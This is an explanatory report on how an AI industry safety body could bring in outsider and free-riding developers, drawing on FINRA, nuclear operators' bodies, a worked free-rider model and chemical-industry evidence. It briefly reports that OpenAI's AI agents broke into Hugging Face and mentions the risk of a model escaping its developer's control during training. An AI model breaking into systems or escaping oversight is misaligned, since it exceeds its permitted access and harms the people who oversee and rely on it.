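# Bringing outsiders and free riders under an AI industry safety body

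## What an industry safety body is, and which AI developers stand outside one

An industry safety body is an organisation that the firms in an industry fund and partly run. It sets safety rules for those firms and checks whether they follow them. Stockbrokers in the United States have one, and so do the companies that run nuclear power plants. The companies that build the most capable AI models have so far had only looser arrangements: a forum for sharing research and warnings, a plan for a standards authority, and a two-page pledge that six of them signed with the US president in September 2026.

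Most industry safety bodies do roughly the same work. Staff and member firms draft standards, inspectors or testers check whether firms meet them, members report accidents and near misses, and someone decides how to respond when a firm falls short. The bodies differ much more in what happens to a firm that refuses to take part.

### Voluntary clubs and supervised self-regulators

Firms can join or leave a voluntary industry body as they choose, and its rules bind them about as firmly as a promise does. The heaviest penalty it can impose is expulsion, and an expelled firm can keep selling the same products.

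A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) also consists of firms from the industry, but its rules bind them by law and a government agency supervises it. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how this works in American finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, has governed through SROs since 1934. The SRO writes the rules, subject to the SEC's approval. A minor change takes effect as soon as the SRO publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale revision goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. The SRO examines its members, investigates suspected breaches, and can fine a firm, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal to the SRO, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

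An SRO and a club also differ under competition law. Rival AI labs that agree on how long to test a product before selling it may be breaking antitrust rules, and a club doesn't shield them from liability. Thomas argues that competing brokers can coordinate on standards of conduct without this risk because Congress wrote the SRO structure into statute.

Three existing bodies will serve as the main comparisons for AI.

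- FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the SRO for US brokerage firms and the individual brokers who work for them. It took its present form in 2007, when an older brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. More than 3,000 firms belong, since a brokerage firm has to be a member to trade securities.
- INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects US nuclear power plants with teams that include staff from other operators. The industry founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member.
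- WANO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, arranges similar inspections, which it calls peer reviews, across the world. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and practically all operators of commercial nuclear plants belong.

INPO is hard to classify as either a club or an SRO. No statute requires operators to join it, and no agency approves its standards. Thomas calls it an unsupervised self-regulatory organisation, which makes it a club under the definition above. Yet every US operator belongs to it, so legal compulsion is only one way to get firms to join a body. The general method is a membership condition, a rule that makes something a firm needs, such as a market, a licence, insurance or computing power, depend on joining the body or meeting its rules. The law itself sets this condition for brokers, while for nuclear operators it developed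 around licences and insurance.

### Outsiders, free riders, hosts and deployers

An outsider is a developer whose models pose the risks that the body exists to reduce, but who is not bound by the body's rules. A company that makes spam filters is not an outsider to a body concerned with biological weapons, because spam filters don't pose that risk. The same AI company can be inside one body and outside another.

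A free rider is an outsider who benefits from the members' safety work without contributing to it. Suppose the members spend months testing their models, publish their methods, and avoid a disaster. The public continues to trust AI products, and a lab that skipped the tests benefits from that trust while also gaining a head start. Thomas describes the same pressure from the members' side: a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and risks losing the investors who would pay for the computing power behind its next model. Not every outsider is a free rider, since a foreign lab might run equally demanding tests under its own government's rules.

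Several parties can be involved in getting an AI model to its users. The developer trains it, a host runs it on servers for others, and a deployer builds it into a product or uses it in a business. OpenAI does all three with ChatGPT. With an open-weights model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights), so the parties may never have heard of each other. For example, a lab in one country publishes the weights, a cloud company in another country runs the model, and a hospital somewhere else uses it to answer patients' messages. Rules that bind the lab don't necessarily bind the cloud company or the hospital.

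A count of member firms can mislead. Coverage, the share of the industry's risky activity that the body's rules bind, matters more.

### The AI bodies in December 2026

The oldest of these bodies is the Frontier Model Forum. Its name refers to frontier developers, the firms whose models are capable enough to fall under a body's rules, by whatever test that body chooses. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the announcement dates on the Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum's executive director, Meserole, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that the same six firms were its only members in June 2026.

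The Forum publishes guidance on testing and managing dangerous capabilities, pays for outside research, and runs a channel through which members warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a March 2025 agreement under which members share information about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Even this sharing raises questions under competition law, and Meserole asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export rules allow firms to tell each other. The Forum has a policy against lobbying. All six of its board members come from the member firms, one from each, whereas the SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

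The Forum's operating revenue in its 2025 financial year was $3 million, while FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion. Per member, the amounts are similar, at around $430,000 for each brokerage firm and $500,000 for each AI company, but most brokerage firms are small and the Forum's members include some of the richest companies in the world. Testing a frontier model also takes far more computing power than examining a broker's books.

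The Forum meets perhaps half of the definition of an industry safety body given at the start of this section. It examines a firm's safety record when the firm applies to join. An applicant must show, for instance, that its safety reviews can delay or suspend the release of a model. The published criteria include no later inspections and no penalties. Thomas, who would like Congress to turn the Forum into a true SRO, says it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight.

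Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a stronger body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were already talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they planned to go ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of the year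 or early in 2027. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

The fullest account of the plan is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting in Chinese. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify outside auditors. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubted that it has the resources for the job. The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*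 (2026).

SAFA may not closely resemble FINRA. Without the SEC and a legal duty to join, FINRA would be a voluntary association with many tasks. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes SAFA's planned standards as voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are still undefined.

SAFA's scope is just as unsettled. It would decide for itself which models count as frontier models and so need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers will probably fall outside the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reach the threshold. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and shut competitors, especially open-source developers, out of writing the standards. One sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model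 Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation. By early December 2026, SAFA had not launched and no list of members had appeared, so the September reports are still the best guide to whom it would cover.

The three companies had first wanted the government involved. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order. 李 reports that the effort stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, opposed it publicly, and that the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it would step in further. Stan instead says the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both can be true, since public opposition from two of the country's most powerful executives could plausibly have made officials hesitate.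 Either way, Meta and Nvidia, both likely outsiders, seem to have helped shape the body before it existed.

Five days after the SAFA report, Zuckerberg and Huang both signed a safety pledge with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and lists six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The same document also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses. Its terms describe four layers of control inside each company:

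1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor who checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of these people and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now the accord adds no legal duty and has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The pledge to use external auditors requires someone to decide who is qualified, which is one of SAFA's planned jobs, so the accord and SAFA could end up complementing each other. The accord also requires little of a company beyond a promise, which probably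 helps explain why two men who had fought a government-backed body signed it.

| Company | Member of the Frontier Model Forum (June 2026) | Planning SAFA | Signed the September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | no | no |
| Microsoft | yes | no | no |
| Nvidia | no | no | yes |
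| xAI | no | no | yes |

Some of the companies outside SAFA have formed their own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. It started in July 2026 with more than 30 companies, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Uko, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). Within about a week it had passed 120 members and proposed its own guidelines, called SAFE, a name easily confused with SAFA (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). A developer who dislikes SAFA's rules can therefore point to membership of the alliance as proof of good faith.

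### Five kinds of outsider

Developers are outside these bodies for different reasons, and a condition that would bring in one may have no effect on another. A developer can also fit more than one category of outsider. DeepSeek, for example, is a Chinese lab and publishes its model weights.

- Some developers could qualify and stay out anyway. In April 2026 Thomas found that xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum. Whether xAI refused to join is harder to know, because the Forum also demands a safety record and might have turned it down. Musk's signature on the September accord suggests that he does not object to every kind of joint commitment.

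- Others are too small to get in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria call for proof that a firm has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and for a promise to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. A startup with one strong model and eighteen months of cash would fail on the money alone. The Forum publishes its members' names and not those of rejected applicants, so there is no good named example.

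- Developers who release their weights have a commercial reason to be wary of a body that closed labs run. Nvidia, which publishes its Nemotron models openly, is the most prominent. In July 2026 it and 24 other companies signed a letter in defence of open weights while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, points out that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model. Many of them do not primarily build models at all; the list includes server vendors, cloud operators and venture funds, some of which would count as hosts or deployers.

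- Labs abroad answer to other governments and may see an American body as a trade weapon. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading US labs in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and his quarrel is over "who writes them, who gets to participate". G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has picked the other camp: Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, quotes its chief executive calling frontier open models "essential".

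- Members can leave. The Forum has not had this problem, at least up to June 2026, when all four founders and both later arrivals still belonged. If the three-year funding promise runs from the date of joining, however, the founders' term ended in July 2026, and Amazon and Meta will be free to stop paying in May 2027. A firm can also keep its seat and drop the substance. Anthropic, a founding member, abandoned a safety guarantee for its new models in 2026 on the ground that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", and Thomas reports that OpenAI met the same pressure by cutting the time it spent on testing before release. Both companies remained members of the Forum.

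## Working out how much harm outsiders do

Most of these outsiders also save money by staying out. We can work out how much they save, and how much that harms everyone else, by imagining an industry of ten identical firms.

### A worked case with ten firms

In this example, each firm has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. One firm's accident costs every firm $20 million, because customers leave and regulators tighten the rules for the whole industry. A firm that spends $1 million a year on safety cuts its own chance of an accident to 1%.

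The numbers are made up, but accidents do hurt rivals. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tracked the share prices of 735 US firms with chemical operations after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, an accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. In the five years after Bhopal, the average drop was about 1.1%. US nuclear operators are even more exposed to one another's accidents because they share liability for them.

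A firm that spends 1 on safety saves itself 1% of 20, which is 0.2, so it loses a net 0.8. The other nine firms also save 0.2 each. The industry therefore gains 2 from spending 1, yet no firm will spend the money alone.

Now suppose that *k* of the firms form a safety body and each member spends the 1. Every firm in the industry then gains 0.2*k*, whether or not it belongs. A member nets 0.2*k* − 1, while an outsider keeps the full 0.2*k*. The gains below are yearly and relative to an industry where no firm spends anything.

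| Members | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain | Expected accidents per century | Outsiders' share of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | n/a | 10 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 12 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 14 | 57% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 15 | 67% |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 75% |
| 0 | n/a | 0 | 20 | 100% |

When eight of the ten firms are members, the two outsiders make up a fifth of the firms but cause a third of the remaining accidents. They also do nearly three times as well as the members. A body that some firms haven't joined is still worth having, because the eight members already prevent eight of the ten accidents per century that safety spending could prevent.

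If one of the eight members leaves, its net benefit rises from 0.6 to 1.4 a year, because it saves 1 and loses only the 0.2 it gained from its own spending. This gain of 0.8 is the same however many members there are. A membership condition therefore has to be worth more than 0.8 a year to each firm, after allowing for the chance that nobody enforces it. A penalty of 2 that reaches one outsider in four averages only 0.5 per outsider, so firms would still leave.

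When a body has fewer than five members, each one loses more by belonging than it gains, so it is hard to start with two or three firms and grow. Firms could get around this by each promising to start paying once, say, six have signed.

### Changing the assumptions

Real firms are not equally dangerous, so outsiders' share of accidents can differ from their share of firms. Suppose eight of ten firms are members and together cause an average of 8 accidents per century. If the two outsiders each have a 6% chance of an accident a year, they cause 12 per century, or 60% of the total. If they are small labs with a 0.2% chance each, they cause about 5% of the total, and bringing them in may not be worth the effort.

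Firms also differ in how much they have to lose. A firm that would lose 120 from its own accident gains 1.2 by spending 1, so it would pay for safety even if nobody else did. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), give the chemical company Du Pont as an example of a firm so exposed to its industry's reputation that joining makes sense regardless of free riders. They found that larger firms, better-known firms and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to join the industry's safety programme. By the same logic, one would expect the biggest AI labs to found a safety body and the smaller ones to be reluctant to join.

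A more serious change is to let the harm fall on the public. Suppose an accident costs the ten firms nothing and everyone else 200. Safety spending is worth as much to society as before, but when a firm spends 1, neither it nor its rivals get anything back. A body of all ten firms would leave each of them 1 worse off, so even a full membership would hold together only if the membership condition were worth more than 1 to each firm. If the firms and the public split the loss evenly, the members of a ten-firm body just break even, and those of a nine-firm body lose money.

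The worst AI accidents probably fall towards this end. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon would mostly hurt people with no stake in any AI company. The companies would bear some of the damage through lawsuits and new laws, but it is hard to believe they would bear all of it. This makes an appeal to the industry's shared interest weakest for the most serious harms.

The last complication is that outsiders may take members' customers. Suppose that each outsider skips the tests, releases its products earlier, and so takes 0.2 a year in profit from each member. With eight members and two outsiders, a member's net gain falls from 0.6 to 0.2. An outsider now makes 3.2, half from other firms' safety work and half from customers it takes from members. A member that leaves raises its net gain from 0.2 to 2.8, so the membership condition would have to be worth more than 2.6 to keep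 it in, over three times as much as before. The departure also lowers the seven remaining members' net gains to −0.2 each, so a body that looked healthy with eight members could collapse after one exit. Thomas describes this kind of pressure on AI labs, although nobody seems to have measured it reliably.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The best evidence on a voluntary safety programme without real penalties comes from Responsible Care, which the main trade association of US chemical companies launched in 1989 in response to the Bhopal disaster. Every member had to adopt it. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met the waste-reduction requirement with a drive to use less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result.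 One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that ignored the codes, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used the toxic emissions reports that US plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry branch, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

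Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. The second result is less certain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That comparison can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the programme did not make members improve faster, but cautious about saying that it slowed their improvement. Total emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster while members continued at the same rate, perhaps because campaigners had turned their attention to the firms outside.

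The ten-firm case assumes that every member actually spends the 1. A member that stays but secretly stops spending gains 0.8, the same as a member that leaves, and also keeps any benefits that depend on membership. If access to a market or an insurance policy depends on membership alone, it will attract such firms. Responsible Care may have offered a small reward of this sort. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that its members received fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly gentler ones.

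The programme did seem to help the industry's image. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, one firm's accident did negligible damage to its rivals' share prices. Firms outside the programme were protected as much as those inside it, as the ten-firm case assumes. But this protection is worrying if the plants are no cleaner. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by working on public perception without fixing the underlying problem, whereas a fishing cooperative cannot do this once its fishery is empty.

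Later researchers have criticised King and Lenox's method but mostly agreed with their conclusion about pollution. Firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, and those that join may differ in ways that also affect how fast they clean up. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this partly by using facts about a firm's other plants. Pressure on a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead it to join the programme without directly changing what its plant in Louisiana emits. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis,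 with increases of 7 to 9% in some. I would therefore not rely on the exact size of the increase, but neither version found the reduction that the programme promised.

The studies disagree about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by 69%, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. The larger estimate is based on only 304 accidents and just reaches the loosest conventional level of statistical significance. Responsible Care plausibly reduced accidents, but the estimated size of the reduction could be well off.

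Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, offer an explanation for why the same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and a firm can prevent accidents fairly cheaply once its managers focus on safety. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, and those from leading firms pressed the laggards at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often takes new equipment and earns the firm little. In terms of the ten-firm case, a firm's own gain from preventing accidents may already have been close to the cost, so a little pressure was enough.

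Third-party checks did not clearly fix the programme. By 2002 the association had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) reports the same for accidents at 1,136 plants. Perhaps the auditors checked paperwork more than results, or perhaps the consequences of failing an audit were too small. Either would be a warning to an AI body that plans to certify auditors before deciding what happens to a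 lab that fails.

### When groups cooperate without compulsion

Many groups keep their agreements without an outside enforcer. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in 2009 for studying how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* describes fishers, irrigators and herders who make binding promises to one another, monitor their neighbours and punish those who break their word. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies and found good support for the eight principles Ostrom had drawn from such cases. Businesses can do this too. Barnett and King cite research on hotel owners at Niagara Falls who agreed to limit development, which protected the view that attracted their guests.

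Talking seems to matter a great deal for cooperation. Ostrom, in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports laboratory experiments in which participants took less from a shared resource once they could discuss it, even though nothing they said was binding. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a similar experiment in which talk and informal agreements raised cooperation but letting participants penalise one another did not. This is evidence against relying on penalties alone, though laboratory groups, unlike AI companies, have no shareholders and no rivals about to release a product.

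In the ten-firm case, suppose that all ten firms belong and agree to stop spending if anyone cheats. A cheat gains 0.8 for each year that the others fail to notice, then loses the 1.0 a year that cooperation was worth to it. If they notice after one year, cheating is profitable only for a firm that values next year's money at less than 44% of this year's. If they take three years, that threshold rises to 76%. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when detection is slow or firms are impatient, and a startup with eighteen months of cash is very impatient.

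The threat to stop spending also has to be believable. When one firm leaves a body of ten, the nine others still net 0.8 each, so the leaver knows that carrying out the threat would hurt them. The threat becomes credible only when membership is close to five. At six members, one departure leaves five firms that gain nothing from carrying on. A voluntary body might therefore settle at around six firms out of ten. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical study with a similar result, in which a critical number of firms keep a programme going while the rest free ride. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, found evidence that chemical firms stayed in Responsible Care for a similar reason, to keep alive a programme that helped the whole industry.

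AI meets one of the favourable conditions, since only a few firms build frontier models, but it does worse on the others. Overfishing reduces the fishers' own catch, whereas a lab may not feel the harm that its model does to strangers. Rivals cannot easily see whether a lab cut its testing short. Antitrust law makes the companies nervous about talking to each other, although talking worked best in the experiments. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests a middle position between Ostrom's villages and full compulsion, in which most firms may comply willingly so long as someone forces the free-riding minority to comply as well.

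### Measuring coverage

To estimate how much risk outsiders account for, a designer has to measure coverage, and the result can vary widely with the measure used. In 1996, the 160 or so members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, were about a tenth of the chemical firms in King and Lenox's sample but owned roughly a third of the plants. Members of the trade association that ran the program together produced most of the industry's output.

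For AI, there are at least four things to count. The table uses an invented industry in which eight of ten developers belong to the body. One of the two outsiders publishes many open-weights models that are cheap to train and popular with businesses.

| What is counted | Members | Outsiders | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Models capable enough to fall under the rules | 16 | 24 | 40% |
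| Training compute (units of 10^26 operations) | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Usage (trillions of tokens a day) | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The body could truthfully announce that it covers 90% of the industry, and a critic could truthfully reply that it covers 40%.

Counting firms is easy once someone has decided which firms to include, but it gives a tiny lab the same weight as Google. Counting models comes closer to measuring the source of the risk. However, developers release models in several sizes and versions, and other people modify open-weights models and publish the results. Whoever keeps the count has to decide when a modified copy is a new model, and a rule that counts most of them could double the total.

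Training compute is harder to inflate. A common estimate is that training a standard language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. Compute is a reasonable guide to where the most capable new models will come from, but a poor guide to how many people will use them. It can also understate the abilities of a small model that learned from the answers of a much larger one.

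Usage is the better guide to harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or bad medical advice. Hosts and developers can count the tokens their own servers process, but nobody can count what people run on private machines. In the invented industry, if people privately ran another 20 trillion tokens a day on the outsider's open models, the share of usage the body covers would fall from 60% to 50%, but no published figure would change.

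A body worried about several kinds of harm needs more than one of these numbers, and it should choose them before it knows which ones make it look best. For dangers that can arise inside a lab before release, such as a model escaping its developer's control during training, compute is the natural starting point. For misuse by the public, usage and how much harm each model could help people do matter more. One outsider's model that gives real help with biological weapons could matter more than a thousand harmless chatbots, even if hardly anyone used it.

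Coverage is also different from the outsiders' share of the remaining accidents. In the ten-firm case, eight equally risky firms out of ten give 80% coverage, and the outsiders cause a third of the remaining accidents. If the members cut their chance of an accident to 0.1% each, the outsiders would cause five of every six accidents, but coverage would still be 80% and the outsiders would be no more dangerous than before.

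## How US law made FINRA membership compulsory for brokers

In the ten-firm case, a membership condition had to be worth more than 0.8 a year to keep a firm in. For US stockbrokers, the condition is worth their whole business, because a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA can no longer legally trade most securities for its customers. No saving on compliance would make up for that. Congress built this arrangement in stages between 1938 and 1983, and the SEC closed one large gap only in 2023.

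### How the duty to join works

Brokers' duty to join FINRA comes from section 15 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, now in the U.S. Code as *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*. It works in four steps.

1. A firm that wants to trade securities across state lines must register with the SEC. Brokers whose business stays within one state, and who don't use a national exchange, are exempt.
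2. The SEC has 45 days to approve the application or to start proceedings on whether to refuse it. It can refuse a firm that lied on its application, for example, or one with a recent conviction for fraud or theft.
3. The approval has no effect until the firm joins a registered securities association. A firm that trades only on one stock exchange can join that exchange instead.
4. Section 15(b)(8) makes it illegal for a registered firm to trade unless it belongs to such an association or trades only on an exchange of which it is a member.

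The condition on registration applies to new firms, while Section 15(b)(8) covers firms that resign from the association or are expelled. Those firms lose the right to trade even if the SEC leaves their registration in place.

Section 15 doesn't name FINRA, and in principle another group of brokers could register a rival association, but none has. The SEC describes FINRA as the only registered national securities association, although the National Futures Association holds a limited registration for brokers who trade futures on securities.

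If brokers had to join an association that could reject any applicant, established brokers could use it to shut rivals out of the market. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code guards against this by requiring the association's rules to let any registered broker join, except those with a disqualifying record. The association must also be able to enforce both the securities laws and its own rules.

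FINRA had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, and 639,723 individual brokers worked for them. FINRA's chief economist, Sokobin (2026), reports in *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot* that 163 firms left during the year and 98 joined, all of them small. Newcomers can therefore get in, but the number of small members has fallen from 3,048 to 2,832 in recent years. Sokobin lists regulatory costs among the likely reasons the industry is concentrating.

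### From an optional body to a legal duty

Brokers tried to police themselves before they had a statute for it. In 1934 the Investment Bankers Association put forward a code of fair competition under the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency that approved such codes for whole industries. That scheme ended in 1935, and in 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let brokers form associations to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. According to *The NASD* (McGowan, 1974), the alternative was minutely detailed government regulation, a much larger SEC and higher costs for taxpayers. George Mathews, an SEC commissioner, told Congress that government was poorly placed to control ethical practices in the business and would need organised help from inside it.

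The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, started in 1939. Brokers did not have to join, but the Maloney Act let the NASD forbid its members to offer non-members better terms than they offered the general public. For example, suppose a company sells new bonds to the public at $1,000 each, and the firm managing the sale supplies them to other member dealers at $980. A member that resells a bond at the public price earns $20, while a non-member has to pay $1,000 for the bond and earns nothing.

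This gave firms that depended on selling new issues a strong reason to join, and membership was cheap. The SEC's special study of the securities markets (1963) recorded a basic fee of $65 in 1961 and a charge of $3.50 per person, with further charges on some kinds of business. But a firm that seldom bought from other dealers had little use for a dealer's discount, and so had little reason to join.

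The SEC also questioned how hard the NASD worked. In the same study, the SEC (1963) observed that the NASD had dealt with some problems, including dealers' markups, only after officials prodded it. It concluded that there had been some basis for the old fear that brokers might use self-regulation to avoid regulation altogether.

In 1964 Congress let the SEC directly regulate brokers that did not belong to the NASD, and the next year the SEC set qualification rules and fees for them. The programme became known as SECO, short for "SEC only". A broker could still refuse to join the NASD, but SEC staff would then inspect it.

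Nearly twenty years later, many firms still preferred direct SEC supervision. The SEC (1983) put their number at 600 when the programme ended. For a rough comparison, the NASD had 3,665 members at the end of 1973.

Congress abolished SECO in June 1983 through *Public Law 98-38* (1983), after the SEC and the NASD worked together for the change, and the 600 firms came under the NASD. Cost was probably a large part of the reason, since inspecting these firms took up SEC staff, whereas the NASD charged its members for much of its work. The same act let the SEC accept money from outside organisations for travel and subsistence, which also suggests a tight budget.

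The NASD could take on the extra firms because it already had a national inspection staff. It had fourteen district offices, and in 1973 it had examined members' main offices 3,737 times, about once per member.

Its inspections were far from perfect. The SEC checks the work of self-regulators by examining some brokers itself and comparing the results. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, these checks found 376 violations in the 1982 financial year that the self-regulators could have caught but didn't, 661 in 1983 and 628 in 1984. The former SECO firms can't explain much of the rise, since they moved to the NASD less than four months before the 1983 financial year ended. Making every firm join brings them all under inspection, but a designer still has to make the inspections good.

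### The trading firms that used Rule 15b9-1

The Exchange Act lets the SEC exempt brokers from the duty to join, and one exemption grew beyond its original purpose. In 1965 the SEC excused exchange members who had no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading away from their own exchange. It meant this for people who worked on an exchange floor and did a little business elsewhere. In 1976 it stopped counting trades that a firm made with its own money through another registered broker toward the $1,000 limit. The exemption has been called Rule 15b9-1 since 1983.

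Computers then replaced most floor trading. A firm could join a single exchange, trade with its own money at high speed across the whole market, and stay out of FINRA. In *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023), the SEC counted 73 registered firms that belonged to an exchange but not to FINRA in September 2022, and 64 in April 2023.

In April 2023, 45 of the 64 firms outside FINRA placed orders in listed shares. Their off-exchange trades came to about $405 billion, or 5.6% of all such trading that month. Twelve firms did 90% of this, and one did more than half. The 64 firms were equal to only about 2% of FINRA's membership, so counting firms would have understated how much trading was outside FINRA.

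The exemption also kept FINRA from seeing the whole market for US government bonds, which trade entirely off exchanges. FINRA's members must report these trades to a FINRA database, but the exempt firms did not have to, so a trade between two exempt firms could go unreported if no member was involved. In 2022, seven exempt firms traded more than $6 trillion of government bonds on electronic platforms, about 3.7% of the total volume reported to the database.

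These firms already answered to the SEC and to their exchanges, and the exchanges could pay FINRA to police them. But FINRA then had to apply each exchange's rules as that exchange interpreted them, and it had less freedom to choose what to investigate. Opponents of a change said this oversight was enough and membership would cost too much. The SEC replied that such arrangements could not give FINRA direct authority over the firms. The contracts can also expire or end early, which makes them a weak substitute for membership.

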